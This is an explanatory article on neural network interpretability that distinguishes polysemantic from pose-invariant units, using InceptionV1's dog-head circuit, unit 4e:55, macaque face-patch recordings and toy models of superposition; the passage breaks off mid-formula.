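# Polysemanticity and pose invariance in neural network features, and how to test for them

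## What the two properties are, shown on two units of one network

Polysemanticity and pose invariance are two properties that a single unit of an artificial neural network can have. A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated things, such as cats and cars. A pose-invariant unit responds to one thing, such as a dog's head, whichever way it faces the camera. Both terms come from interpretability research, the study of what the internal parts of a trained network compute. A standard way to find out what a unit does is to look at the images that activate it most strongly. The two properties are easy to confuse because in both cases these images look very different from one another.

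Both properties occur in InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), a network that sorts photographs into the thousand or so categories of the ImageNet dataset. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes one polysemantic unit and one pose-invariant unit in this network.

### Units, channels and directions

InceptionV1 passes an image through a sequence of layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit outputs one number, its activation. To get that number, the unit multiplies each activation arriving from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products, and replaces the total with zero if it is negative. With h₁, h₂, … for the incoming activations, w₁, w₂, … for the weights and b for a constant that belongs to the unit:

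activation = max(0, w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b)

Training sets the weights and constants, which then stay fixed. An earlier unit excites a later one if the weight between them is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative.

The layers are convolutional, so the network applies the same weights at every position in the image. A curve detector therefore exists in many copies, one per position, and the set of copies is called a channel. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an earlier article on the same network, writes a single copy as layer[x, y, z], where x and y are the position and z is the channel. Since the copies differ only in position, people mostly study whole channels. Here, "unit" can mean either a single copy or a whole channel. The label 4e:55 means channel 55 of the layer called mixed4e.

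Each copy takes in only a patch of the image, called its receptive field. Receptive fields grow with depth because a unit combines several neighbouring units of the layer below, whose patches together cover a larger area. *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks* (Goodfellow, Le and colleagues, 2009) tested a two-layer network whose receptive fields measured 11 by 11 pixels in the first layer and 31 by 31 in the second. A unit that responds to something as large as a head therefore has to be in a fairly deep layer.

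The glossary of *Zoom In* defines a feature as "a scalar function of the input", meaning anything that assigns a single number to each image. A unit's activation is a feature, and so is a weighted combination of the activations in a layer. If the layer has n units, its activations on one image are n numbers, or a point in n-dimensional space. The units are the coordinate axes of that space, and a weighted combination is a direction in it. In an example from *Feature Visualization*, adding a "black and white" unit to a "mosaic" unit yields a direction that corresponds to black-and-white mosaics. Directions matter for polysemanticity because even if a layer's units each respond to several unrelated things, other directions in the space might each correspond to only one.

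### The dog-head unit and unit 4e:55

ImageNet contains about a hundred breeds of dog, and InceptionV1 has many units that respond to parts of dogs. One of them responds to dog heads, and Olah and colleagues believe it does so regardless of pose. They first used feature visualisation, which repeatedly adjusts an image's pixels to raise the unit's activation. The resulting shape is geometrically impossible, but they found it very informative about what excites the unit. They also collected the photographs from the dataset that activate the unit strongly, and these agreed with the synthetic image. As a further check, they suggest rendering a three-dimensional model of a dog's head from different angles. Earlier units for left-facing and right-facing heads both feed into this one, which is further evidence that it responds regardless of pose.

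Unit 4e:55 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues conclude that it is not responding to a curve or texture that all three share. The synthetic images for the unit contain a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, "not some subtle shared feature". They attribute units like this to superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has units.

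*Feature Visualization* had described the same unit in 2017 as responding to cats, foxes and cars. The later list omits foxes and adds cat legs. The difference is small, but it is a reminder that a list of a unit's "meanings" is somebody's summary of a limited number of pictures.

### Multifaceted, polysemantic and pure

The dog-head unit and unit 4e:55 are both multifaceted, which the glossary of *Zoom In* defines as responding to several different cases. The dog-head unit is multifaceted because it responds to heads in left profile and in right profile, which are very different arrangements of pixels.

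A polysemantic feature responds to multiple *unrelated latent variables*, while a pure feature, which later work mostly calls "monosemantic", responds to only one. A latent variable is a property of the depicted scene that can vary, such as whether a dog's head is present or which way it faces. It is not read directly from the pixels.

So polysemantic units are the multifaceted units whose cases are unrelated. "Multifaceted" describes how much the inputs vary visually, while "pure" and "polysemantic" describe what in the scene accounts for those inputs. A unit can therefore be both multifaceted and pure. The dog-head unit is supposed to respond to many appearances of one latent variable, which would make it both.

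A unit can respond to varied images and still represent a mostly coherent idea, even when the variety doesn't come from pose. *Feature Visualization* shows a unit in a later layer, channel 9 of mixed5a, that responds to different kinds of balls. These are different objects, so rotating one would not produce the others. The article still treats the unit as representing a mostly coherent idea, and contrasts it with 4e:55, which it calls a strange mixture. Variety among the images that strongly activate a unit therefore shows that the unit is multifaceted, but not whether it is polysemantic or pose-invariant.

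### A definition of pose invariance

Let x(o, p) be an image of object o in pose p, where pose means the object's orientation in three dimensions relative to the camera. Let f(x(o, p)) be the unit's activation on that image. The unit is pose-invariant for the object o, over a set of poses P, if

1. f(x(o, p)) stays nearly constant as p ranges over P, and
2. f(x(o, p)) is, for every p in P, well above the unit's response to other objects.

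Both conditions are necessary to the definition. A unit that outputs 8 for every image satisfies the first, because its response to a dog's head does not change as the head turns. But it also outputs 8 for a teapot and for a blank wall, so it detects nothing.

Goodfellow and colleagues built this requirement into their invariance score. They counted a unit as "firing" when its activation exceeded a threshold, which they tried to set so that the unit fired on 1% of random inputs. The share of random inputs on which the unit fires is its global firing rate, G. They then took inputs that activate the unit almost maximally, applied small transformations to each, and measured how often the unit still fired. This is the local firing rate, L, and the score is L divided by G. A unit that fires on 1% of random inputs and still fires after every transformation scores 1/0.01 = 100. The unit that always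 outputs 8 can't reach the 1% target because it fires on either everything or nothing. With a threshold below 8, both rates equal 1, so the score is 1. A unit that fires at random on 1% of all inputs, transformed or not, would also score 1.

Anyone using the definition has to choose how constant "nearly constant" is, how high "well above" is, and which poses belong to P, because none of these has a natural value. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant*, by Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, observes that what people mean by calling a network invariant depends strongly on context. A claim of invariance is checkable if it specifies the poses and the allowed variation, as in "the response varies by less than a tenth between 60 degrees left and 60 degrees right". Researchers often call this graded version "tolerance". For the dog-head unit, the wiring distinguishes left-facing from right-facing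 heads, but calling the unit "pose-invariant" doesn't specify whether P also includes heads seen from behind.

The second condition also has a gap, because nobody can test every other object. Goodfellow and colleagues raise this about neurons in the human medial temporal lobe that respond to the actress Halle Berry from different perspectives and at different scales, and even to her written name. They point out that those neurons might also respond to other things in a larger set of images.

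The same gap matters for 4e:55. If its response to a cat's face held steady as the cat turned its head, an experimenter who compared cats only with teapots, chairs and trees would find both conditions satisfied and report a pose-invariant cat detector. The second condition would fail if cars were added to the comparison, so an experimenter using this definition would detect the unit's polysemanticity only by including them.

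### Equivariance, and turning in depth

Invariance has a close relative that sounds similar and works quite differently. Let g be a transformation, such as a rotation by a certain angle, and let g·x be the image x after that transformation. Invariance requires

f(g·x) = f(x),

so that the response ignores the change. Equivariance requires

f(g·x) = g·f(x),

so that the response changes in step with the input. In the second equation f has to stand for a whole list of activations, since g acts on the right-hand side by moving activations from one place in the list to another.

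Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, illustrate this with the ten curve detectors of InceptionV1, which respond to the same kind of curve in different orientations. When the image is rotated by a tenth of a full turn, each detector's activation passes, approximately, to its neighbour. None of the ten is invariant to rotation, since each responds near its own orientation and falls off on either side. One can recover the curve's orientation by checking which detector is active, but not from the activation of an invariant unit.

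Convolution gives another example by construction. When the image shifts to the right, the pattern of activations within each channel does too, apart from the effects of downsampling.

Both examples involve transformations in the image plane. The notation g·x is valid only if the transformed image can be computed from the original. This is true of shifts, changes of scale and rotations in the plane, which move the pixels and leave nothing missing except at the borders. It is not true of rotations in depth. A photograph of the left side of a dog's head does not contain the right side, so no operation on its pixels alone can reveal what the right side looks like. The definition of pose invariance therefore uses x(o, p), which keeps the object and its pose separate, instead of g·x.

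Goodfellow and colleagues ran into this problem when they wanted separate measurements for translation, rotation in the plane and rotation in depth. They filmed natural scenes at sixty frames per second and used the patches at the same place up to five frames earlier or later as the "transformed" versions of an image patch. A film of a camera moving around an object contains real rotation in depth, so nobody has to synthesise it.

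Mirroring a photograph is a partial exception. A mirrored photograph of a left-facing head looks like a right-facing head, because heads are roughly symmetrical. For such objects, mirroring can replace one particular turn in depth, but not the turns in between. Tilting or shifting photographs gives no direct evidence about pose.

### Unrelated at which level?

A unit is polysemantic if it responds to unrelated things, but whether things count as unrelated depends on how finely one categorizes them. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, give the example of a unit that responds to both cats and dogs, which is monosemantic at the level of mammals but polysemantic at the level of species. They don't treat either term as having a fixed formal definition, and they note that whether a unit counts as polysemantic also depends on the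 inputs and the evaluation procedure.

Published classifications show this difficulty. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) classifies a unit that responds to airplanes and airports as monosemantic, and one that responds to donuts and carrots as polysemantic. Someone with a slightly different sense of what belongs together could swap the two labels, since donuts and carrots are both food and an airport is not a kind of airplane. The paper also notes that the distinction is sometimes unclear, because a higher-level concept may cover several lower-level ones.

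Whether a unit responds to one thing or several depends on how broad the categories are, and this is as true of the dog-head unit as of the others. If each breed counts as a separate category, the dog-head unit responds to many different things. Unit 4e:55 responds to both cats and cars, but these count as one thing if the category is "physical objects". This raises the question of whether the distinction is only a matter of taste.

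A proposed common description makes predictions that can be tested. If a unit responds to cats and dogs because it responds to mammals, it should also respond to horses. If horses leave it inactive, "mammal" is the wrong description, even though it covers both cats and dogs. "Physical object" fails for 4e:55 in the same way, unless the unit also responds to teapots. A description has to fit the images that leave the unit inactive as well as those that activate it. This test doesn't determine the right level of description, since someone who insisted on species could still call a real mammal detector a union of species. But it does rule out descriptions stretched after the fact to cover whatever activated the unit.

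It also means that a better description can overturn a judgment of "unrelated". Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, argued in October 2026 that cat faces and car fronts share a pointed, V-shaped contour, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*.

### What depends on the distinction

This matters in practice because researchers want to read a network's weights as statements about the world. When a wheel unit has a positive weight to a car unit, the obvious reading is that wheels are evidence of cars. This reading works because each unit has one meaning.

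If two connected units each have five unrelated meanings, the network still has only a single weight between them at any given relative position. That weight might serve any of 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of meanings, and Olah and colleagues point out that one cannot consider these pairs individually. Training may have arrived at the weight because of one pair, with the other 24 being side effects that other units cancel out, but one can't tell this from the weight's value alone.

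A unit that responds to five poses of a single object does not create this problem. If one unit responds to a dog's head from five directions and the next responds to a whole dog from five directions, the weight between them still means "dog heads are evidence of dogs". Someone who mistook the first unit for a polysemantic one would try to split it into parts, turning one interpretable connection into several. The opposite mistake is worse, because someone who took 4e:55 for a cat detector would interpret all of its outgoing weights as being about cats, including any that are there because of cars.

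## How a network builds a unit that responds to every view of an object

InceptionV1's dog-head unit responds to both left and right profiles, although no single arrangement of snout, eye and ear fits both. Olah and colleagues traced the connections that produce this response through four layers.

### The dog-head circuit

For three layers, InceptionV1 handles left-facing and right-facing dog heads separately. Each layer has units for things that face left and mirrored units for things that face right. The left-facing units excite the left-facing units of the next layer and inhibit the right-facing ones, and the right-facing units do the reverse. This sharpens the contrast between the two directions, because a patch with some evidence for both excites neither pathway much. Units after these layers have positive weights from both pathways, so they respond to a head facing either way. Olah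 and colleagues call this pattern "unioning over cases".

Each connection between two channels is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position. The weights show where the earlier unit has to be active to excite the later one. For example, some units in the circuit respond to a head together with a neck, but the head excites them only if it is on the correct side of the neck, which is the left for a left-facing dog.

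Position also matters in the union step. Left-facing heads excite the union unit over a region that extends from the centre of its window in one direction, and right-facing heads excite it over a region that extends in another. The snout is at the left end of a left-facing head and the right end of a right-facing one, so centring both heads on the same spot would put their snouts in different places. Offsetting the regions allows the snouts to fall at the same point.

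These grids are slightly idealised. Many connections in InceptionV1 consist of two sets of weights in a row, and Olah and colleagues multiply the two together, leaving out a ReLU between them (the max(0, …) step of a unit's activation).

A pathway that is visible in the weights may still have little effect on what the network does, and editing the weights is one way to check. In the 2020 slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah reports that removing the right-facing head-and-neck detector causes the network to misclassify animals that face right. We would expect this if the two directions have separate pathways. If the network only checked for eyes, fur and a snout in any arrangement, removing one detector should not affect one direction in particular. But Olah reports the result in a single line without error rates, so it's unclear how many right-facing animals the edited network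 misclassified, or whether it also misclassified some left-facing ones. The result also concerns the network's final classification, not the activation of the union unit.

### What the inhibition adds

A toy version of the circuit shows why the pathways inhibit each other. Let l be the evidence for a left-facing head and r the evidence for a right-facing one. If one step stands in for all three layers of inhibition, the left pathway outputs ReLU(l − r) and the right pathway outputs ReLU(r − l). The union unit adds them:

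U = ReLU(l − r) + ReLU(r − l) = |l − r|

At most one of the two terms is above zero, so the total is the size of the difference. A simpler unit would add the evidence directly, as l + r. With some invented values, the two units compare as follows:

| Image | l | r | Union, \|l − r\| | Plain sum, l + r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head in left profile | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Head in right profile | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
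| Jumble of left-facing and right-facing parts | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Head seen from the front | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.2 |

Both units respond equally to the two profiles, but the plain sum is almost twice as high for the jumble as for a real head, while the union unit does not respond to the jumble. Olah and colleagues therefore note that the circuit has some properties of XOR, the logical operation that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They were somewhat surprised that training had found this solution, since adding up the parts would have been easier.

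The last row is a problem for the union because a head seen from the front gives some evidence for each direction, and the two cancel out. Inhibition weak enough for the union to respond to a frontal head makes it respond even more strongly to the jumble, because both have l = r and the jumble has more of each. For example, if each pathway subtracts only three quarters of the other's evidence, the union's output is 0.925 for a profile, 0.3 for a frontal head and 0.5 for the jumble.

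The unit therefore needs some other input for frontal views, such as a detector for two eyes above a snout. Olah and colleagues note in a footnote that parts of heads also influence the later head detectors through more direct pathways, which bypass the left-facing and right-facing units. These pathways could supply the response to frontal heads, although the footnote doesn't say whether they do. If they only add up parts, they would also raise the response to jumbled parts. How selective the real unit is for a properly arranged frontal head thus depends on connections that the left-and-right explanation omits.

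The union also doesn't require its two cases to be views of the same object. A unit that added a cat detector to a car detector would have the same form, so the wiring of a pose-invariant unit can look like that of a polysemantic one.

### Ignoring the arrangement of parts

The simplest way for a unit to tolerate changes in view is to add up an object's parts regardless of where they are. The unit then responds to any view in which enough of the parts are visible, but it also responds when the parts are scattered.

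Trained networks do rely on this to some extent. In *Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks*, Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues (2024) studied AlexNet, an older network trained on ImageNet. They selected late-layer units that responded alike to mirrored views of an object, such as the left and right side of a car. For each of 225 objects, they found the quarter of the pixels that contributed most to these units' responses, greyed out the rest, and moved the remaining pieces to random places. After the shuffling, the units still responded mostly alike to mirrored views, so the match depended mostly on which local features were present and little on the overall layout.

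This doesn't contradict the dog-head circuit, which is in a different network and has weights that do depend on position. But it means we can't assume that every unit that responds to both profiles uses such a circuit.

### Pooling over stored views

Another route is to store several views of an object and add up how well a new image matches each of them. Leibo, Liao and colleagues (2016), in *View-tolerant face recognition and Hebbian learning imply mirror-symmetric neural tuning*, analyse a model of this kind for faces. The model stores n views w₁, …, wₙ of one familiar person, the template. Its response to a new image x is

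μ(x) = (1/n) [η(x·w₁) + η(x·w₂) + … + η(x·wₙ)]

The dot product x·wᵢ is large when the new image resembles the i-th stored view, and η is a nonlinear function such as squaring. Suppose x shows a stranger at 40 degrees to the left. The template's view at 40 degrees matches best, and how well it matches depends on how much the stranger looks like the person in the template. Views at very different angles add almost nothing to the total. If the stranger turns to 10 degrees, a different stored view matches best, but it matches about as well, so the total is about the same. A pose between two stored views partly matches both, so the model interpolates between them. With several templates, the list of totals describes the stranger's face and changes little as the head turns.

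Leibo and colleagues tested this on 40 computer-generated faces, rendered every 5 degrees from −95 to 95 degrees. In each of five runs, 20 faces served as templates and the other 20 were new to the model. The task was to judge whether two pictures showed the same person. The model did better than the simpler image description it took as input, but its performance fell as the range of poses widened, so its tolerance to changes in pose is only approximate.

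The model only works if the views that feed one total belong to the same person. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a brain could group views by time, since successive moments of visual experience almost always show the same object. It also matters that the templates are faces. *Why The Brain Separates Face Recognition From Object Recognition* points out that rotation in depth changes images of faces differently from images of other kinds of objects. Stored views of cars would therefore be a poor guide to how a face changes as it turns.

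Symmetry reduces the number of views the model has to store. If a stored view covers about 30 degrees on either side, a view at +30 degrees covers 0 to 60 degrees. Its mirror image can serve as a view at −30 degrees, so a single observation covers −60 to 60 degrees.

### Mirror-symmetric neurons in the macaque

Neurons in the monkey brain appear to use the same symmetry. In *Functional Compartmentalization and Viewpoint Generalization Within the Macaque Face-Processing System*, Freiwald and Tsao (2010) recorded from two macaques' face patches, small areas of the temporal lobe in which most neurons respond selectively to faces. The monkeys saw 200 pictures of 25 people, each at eight head orientations: both full profiles, both half profiles, straight ahead, up, down and from behind.

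| Patch | Effect of head orientation | Neurons that distinguish individuals | Average delay of the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML/MF (middle) | Strong, with each view distinct | 19% | 88 ms |
| AL (anterior lateral) | Strong, but similar for mirrored views | 45% | 104 ms |
| AM (anterior medial) | Weak, except for the back of the head | 73% | 124 ms |

In AL, 92 of 215 neurons responded at least twice as strongly to one of the full profiles as to a frontal face. Profile neurons in ML/MF responded to only one of the two profiles, but these AL neurons responded to both, and their response to the less preferred profile averaged 92% of their response to the preferred one. Freiwald and Tsao also tested 57 AL neurons with rendered heads that turned up and down, left and right, and in the picture plane. Of these neurons, 43 had two separate response peaks at mirror-symmetric head orientations.

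Many of the profile neurons had not seemed selective for faces in an earlier test, because that test used only frontal faces. A similar mistake is possible with artificial units when the test images leave out the poses a unit responds to most strongly.

By AM, the population response depended more on who was in the picture than on the pose. For instance, the response to one person in left profile was more like the response to the same person looking up than the response to someone else in left profile. The monkeys had never met these people, so the tolerance to pose extended to new faces.

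The delays suggest that the signal passes from ML/MF through AL to AM, and Freiwald and Tsao propose a wiring scheme based on this order. Neurons for single views feed neurons that pool mirrored profiles, mirrored half profiles, or the straight, upward and downward views, and a last stage pools all these groups. Neurons for profile and frontal views inhibit each other. The scheme resembles the dog-head circuit, except that the frontal views have their own group, which the toy union lacked. It is probably too simple, because view-invariant information about identity in AL and AM kept building up over time, which a single pass through the stages wouldn't produce.

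The evidence in humans is less direct. The review *Representational geometry* reports that many visual areas responded similarly to heads turned 60 degrees left and 60 degrees right. *Mapping macaque to human cortex with natural scene responses* notes that some researchers think low-level image features could explain such results. Brain imaging averages over many neurons, so a similarity in brightness or contrast between mirrored pictures might be enough to produce similar responses.

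### Where mirror symmetry comes from

The stored-view model can go from single views to near-invariance without any mirror-symmetric stage, so the AL neurons need a further explanation. Leibo and colleagues derive one from a learning rule. In Oja's rule, a neuron strengthens the connections that are active when it is active, while a correction keeps its weights from growing without limit:

Δw = α(xy − y²w)

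Here x is the input, y is the neuron's output, and α is the learning rate. The weights converge to the top principal component, the direction in which the inputs vary most. Variants of the rule give further components. Leibo and colleagues replace the stored views with these components.

Suppose the neuron learns from one face as it turns from left profile to right profile. Since faces are roughly symmetrical, the set of images contains the mirror image of every view, and mirroring all of them gives back the same set. Each principal component must then be either unchanged by mirroring or exactly reversed in sign. (Components that account for equal amounts of variation can mix, but one can choose them so that this still holds.) Write R for mirroring and x₋θ = Rxθ for the view at the opposite angle. Then

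w·x₋θ = w·Rxθ = Rw·xθ = ±(w·xθ)

The responses at θ and −θ are equal or differ only in sign. Squaring removes the sign, so the neuron responds most strongly to some angle and equally strongly to its mirror image.

The argument depends on both Oja's rule and a squaring-like output. Another learning rule, independent component analysis, also made the final totals approximately invariant, but in a simulation it did not produce mirror-symmetric units. Leibo and colleagues take this as a hint that AL learns by something like Oja's rule.

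That conclusion looks weaker because Farzmahdi and colleagues found the same property in ordinary convolutional networks. They rendered 25 objects in each of nine categories from nine angles between −90 and 90 degrees. For every object and every layer of AlexNet, they measured how much the layer's activations differed between each pair of views. They correlated this table of differences with its mirrored version. The correlation is high if the layer distinguishes views but not left from right, and near zero if it ignores the view.

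For faces, chairs, airplanes, tools and animals, the correlation was below 0.1 in the convolutional layers and jumped to above 0.6 in the first fully connected layer, where each unit receives input from every position. The correlation stayed low throughout for fruits and flowers, which have no clear plane of symmetry. It was high from the start for cars and boats, because their fronts and backs are also roughly alike. Farzmahdi and colleagues had equalised brightness and contrast across the images, so neither can account for the result.

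They explain the jump by pooling over position. A unit that averages a channel over all positions tolerates shifts, because the average doesn't depend on where in the channel the activity is. If the channel is equivariant to mirroring, so that its pattern of activity flips with the image, mirroring doesn't change the average either. When they replaced AlexNet's first fully connected layer with these averages, the mirror symmetry was about as strong as before, so the layer's learned weights weren't necessary for it.

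The layers below do need suitable training. Farzmahdi and colleagues trained networks on photographs of house numbers, half of which they had flipped. One network had to give a flipped 7 the same label as a normal 7, and it developed mirror-symmetric responses to faces although its training images contained no faces. Another network was trained on the same images but had to treat flipped digits as ten separate classes, and its mirror symmetry stayed low. The difference therefore came from having to ignore the flip. Training on ImageNet also requires ignoring flips, because a beagle has the same label whichever way it faces.

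Unlike the dog-head circuit, this mechanism averages over position, which works when one channel responds to both a feature and its mirror image. A channel that responds only to left-facing heads stops responding when the image is flipped, and averaging over position doesn't restore the response. The right-facing channel responds instead, so the network has to combine the two channels in the union step.

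Pooling has an advantage over Oja's rule as an explanation of AL because the convolutional networks are mirror-symmetric across the visual field, as the relative position tolerance of AL neurons would suggest. The model of Leibo and colleagues, which uses Oja's rule, is mirror-symmetric only around the middle of the image. Neither account shows that a mirror-symmetric stage is necessary, and a vision transformer, which is not built from convolutions, did not show the rise in mirror symmetry.

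### How tolerance spreads to unfamiliar objects

A network rarely sees every object from every side in training, so some of its tolerance to changes in view has to carry over from one object to another. *Emergent Neural Network Mechanisms for Generalization to Objects in Novel Orientations* (Cooper, Harari and colleagues, 2021) measured how much carries over. The networks were trained to tell apart 50 objects of the same kind, such as 50 models of airplane. They saw between 10 and 40 of the objects in all orientations, and the rest in only a narrow range. They then had to identify the remaining objects in orientations in which they had seen only the others. Random guessing would be right 2% of the time.

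Accuracy rose with the number of fully seen airplanes, even though the number of training images stayed the same. But the gain was mostly limited to orientations that look like a familiar view rotated in the picture plane. In orientations outside the predicted range of generalisation, accuracy was at or below chance. The same pattern appeared with cars and asymmetric abstract shapes, and in several types of network, including a vision transformer.

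Cooper and colleagues could predict in which orientations the networks would recognize an object. Any change of orientation is a single turn around some axis. If the axis points along the camera's line of sight, the turn only rotates the picture. They scored each new orientation on how closely such a turn could reach it from a familiar one, how small a turn was enough, and whether the silhouettes matched. The correlation between the combined prediction and the networks' accuracy was above 0.8 in every condition.

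Cooper and colleagues' explanation is that objects share features. Suppose a unit learns from the fully seen airplanes to respond to a tail fin in many orientations. A partially seen airplane with a similar fin then activates the unit in those orientations too, even though the network never saw this airplane that way. To support this explanation, they compared how evenly units in the second-to-last layer responded across orientations. Where the responses were even for fully seen objects, they were about as even for partially seen ones, and accuracy was higher. This evidence is correlational, and some orientations might be easier for both groups of objects. A more direct test would be to remove the units with shared features and check whether the generalisation disappears.

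The networks identified the fully seen airplanes almost perfectly from every side, even in orientations where the units of the second-to-last layer responded much less evenly. The final layer can presumably combine units that each cover some of the views. A network can therefore recognise an object in every pose without having a pose-invariant unit for it before its output.

It is unclear why the tolerance hardly spreads to turns in depth. Cooper and colleagues speculate that this happens because turning an object in depth hides some of its parts behind others (self-occlusion). The stored-view model does extend its tolerance in depth to new faces, but it is built with the views of each template already grouped, whereas these networks learned only from object labels. Cooper and colleagues suggest that animals may learn to connect views by watching objects turn, which still images don't show.

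## Why one unit comes to respond to unrelated things

A unit that responds to both left and right profiles of a dog is useful to a classifier because both profiles indicate "dog". A unit that responds to both cats and cars is harder to explain, since the network eventually has to tell them apart. The leading explanation is that a layer has fewer units than there are useful features, so some features have to share units. The connections for cars in InceptionV1 were early evidence for this.

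### The car circuit

Layer mixed4c of InceptionV1 contains a unit that detects cars. It responds to car windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom. Olah and colleagues found that in the next layer, the network spreads the car signal over several units that seem to be mainly dog detectors, rather than forming another dedicated car unit.

Olah and colleagues conclude that polysemantic units are "in some sense, deliberate". Training has no intentions, so "deliberate" here means that the network already had a unit for cars alone and mixed its signal with dogs one layer later. If detecting cars and detecting dogs required the same intermediate steps, a network could hardly avoid having units that respond to both. Olah and colleagues believe that sharing saves units for more important tasks, and that a later layer can still recover the dog signal as long as cars and dogs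 don't appear together.

The circuit is good evidence that car detection and dog detection were separable. It is weaker evidence that the mixing happened because it saves units, since the car signal might have ended up on the dog units by accident.

### How a later layer can read a shared signal

Suppose a layer has four units, each of which detects a different breed of dog. Suppose also that a dog adds 1.0 to the unit for its breed, and a car adds 0.5 to all four. A unit in the next layer sums the four activations and detects a car if the total is above 1.5.

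| Image | Activations of the dog units | Sum | Reports a car? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One dog | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1.0 | No |
| A car | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 2.0 | Yes |
| Two dogs of different breeds | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2.0 | Yes, wrongly |
| A car and one dog | 1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 3.0 | Yes |

So the next layer can detect cars even though none of the four units is a car unit. It can still detect the dogs by using a threshold of 0.75 on a single unit, which is above the 0.5 that comes from a car.

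One pair of dogs produces (1, 1, 0, 0) and the other produces (0, 0, 1, 1), and the average of these is the pattern for a car. Any weighted sum therefore gives the car the average of the two pairs' scores, so at least one pair scores at least as high as the car. Any threshold that detects the car will then also report a false car for that pair, as in the third row.

The scheme works only if dogs of different breeds rarely appear together. Suppose each breed and the car appear independently, each in 1% of images. Then about 0.06% of images contain two or more of the breeds, or one for every 17 that contain a car. If each appears in 20% of images instead, 18% contain two or more breeds, almost as many as contain a car.

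Having more units also reduces the overlap between features. If a car adds 1/√m to each of m dog units, its pattern always has length 1, but its overlap with each dog's direction is only 1/√m, which is 0.5 for four units and 0.1 for a hundred. More generally, as Olah and colleagues point out, a space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but for exponentially many that are almost at right angles.

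### The toy model of superposition

Nobody has a complete list of InceptionV1's features, so it's hard to check whether they outnumber its units. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by training small networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen.

Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the n numbers into a smaller number m, and then tries to reconstruct them:

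h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction that represents feature i. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction, where each feature has an importance Iᵢ:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

In one experiment, a network had 5 dimensions to represent 20 features, each 30% less important than the one before. When the features were always active, the network gave the five most important ones directions at right angles to each other and ignored the other fifteen. As the features became sparser, it represented more than five by letting their directions overlap. The overlap began with the less important features and gradually reached the most important ones. A version without the final ReLU represented only the top five, however sparse the features were.

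The smallest case, two features in one dimension, shows why both sparsity and the ReLU matter. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzes features f₁ and f₂ that are each 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. The network stores the single number h = f₁ − f₂, then reads f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h). This is correct unless both features are present, in which case h = 0 and both are read as absent. That happens with probability p² and causes two errors, so the expected error is 2p². If the network instead stores only f₁ and always reports f₂ as absent, the expected error is p, which is larger than 2p² when p is below 1/2.

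Sharing is therefore better whenever p is below 1/2. At p = 0.01, the error is 0.0002 with sharing and 0.01 without it, which is fifty times larger. The ReLU is necessary because it removes the −1 that f₂ would otherwise contribute to the reading of f₁. Without the ReLU, the best linear reading recovers only half the variance of each feature, no matter how rare the features are.

Elhage and colleagues also trained networks on this two-feature problem while varying the second feature's importance from a tenth to ten times that of the first. The networks either did not represent the second feature, stored it in superposition, or gave it the whole dimension, and the transitions between these outcomes were sharp.

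All of this is about directions and doesn't yet imply polysemantic units. The numbers in h can be negative, unlike the activations of a unit in InceptionV1. They also don't pass through an activation function, so rotating all the directions together could give a network that behaves identically. Elhage and colleagues therefore added a ReLU to the middle layer, which makes the individual units matter. Some units then represented a single feature and others several, and polysemantic units became more common as the features became sparser.

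Something similar happened when 40 units had to compute the absolute values of 100 features. Many units had a large weight for one main feature and smaller weights for others. Such a unit's strongest activations come almost entirely from its main feature, while its weaker activations come from a much wider mix of features. The dog units that also carry a car signal may be of this kind.

These experiments show that ordinary training can produce superposition, but not how much of the polysemanticity in real networks comes from it. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what generalises.

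### How much room each feature gets

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat superposition as a problem of dividing up a limited resource. They define the capacity of feature i as the fraction of a dimension that it gets:

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The sum runs over all features, including i itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1, and overlap with other features lowers its capacity. In the example with four dogs and a car, the car overlaps each dog by 0.5, so its capacity is 1/(1 + 4 × 0.25) = 0.5. Each dog overlaps only the car and has a capacity of 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8. The total is 3.7, which cannot exceed the number of dimensions, here 4.

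When capacity is divided to minimize the loss, a small increase in capacity would reduce the loss equally for any two features that share dimensions. Otherwise, moving capacity from one to the other would reduce the loss further. A feature gets a whole dimension to itself if even the last small increase, up to a capacity of 1, reduces the loss by more than this amount. A feature gets no capacity if even the first small increase would reduce the loss by less.

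Sharing also requires diminishing returns. If each extra bit of capacity given to a feature helped more than the last, the best allocation would give some features a full dimension and the rest none. Scherlis and colleagues show that returns diminish in their model when features have high kurtosis, as sparse features do. Such features are usually near zero and occasionally large.

Their model has to compute a weighted sum of squared features, v₁x₁² + v₂x₂² + …, with too few units. The features are independent and have kurtosis k. Feature i shares its capacity with others if

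2λ/(k − 1) < vᵢ < λ

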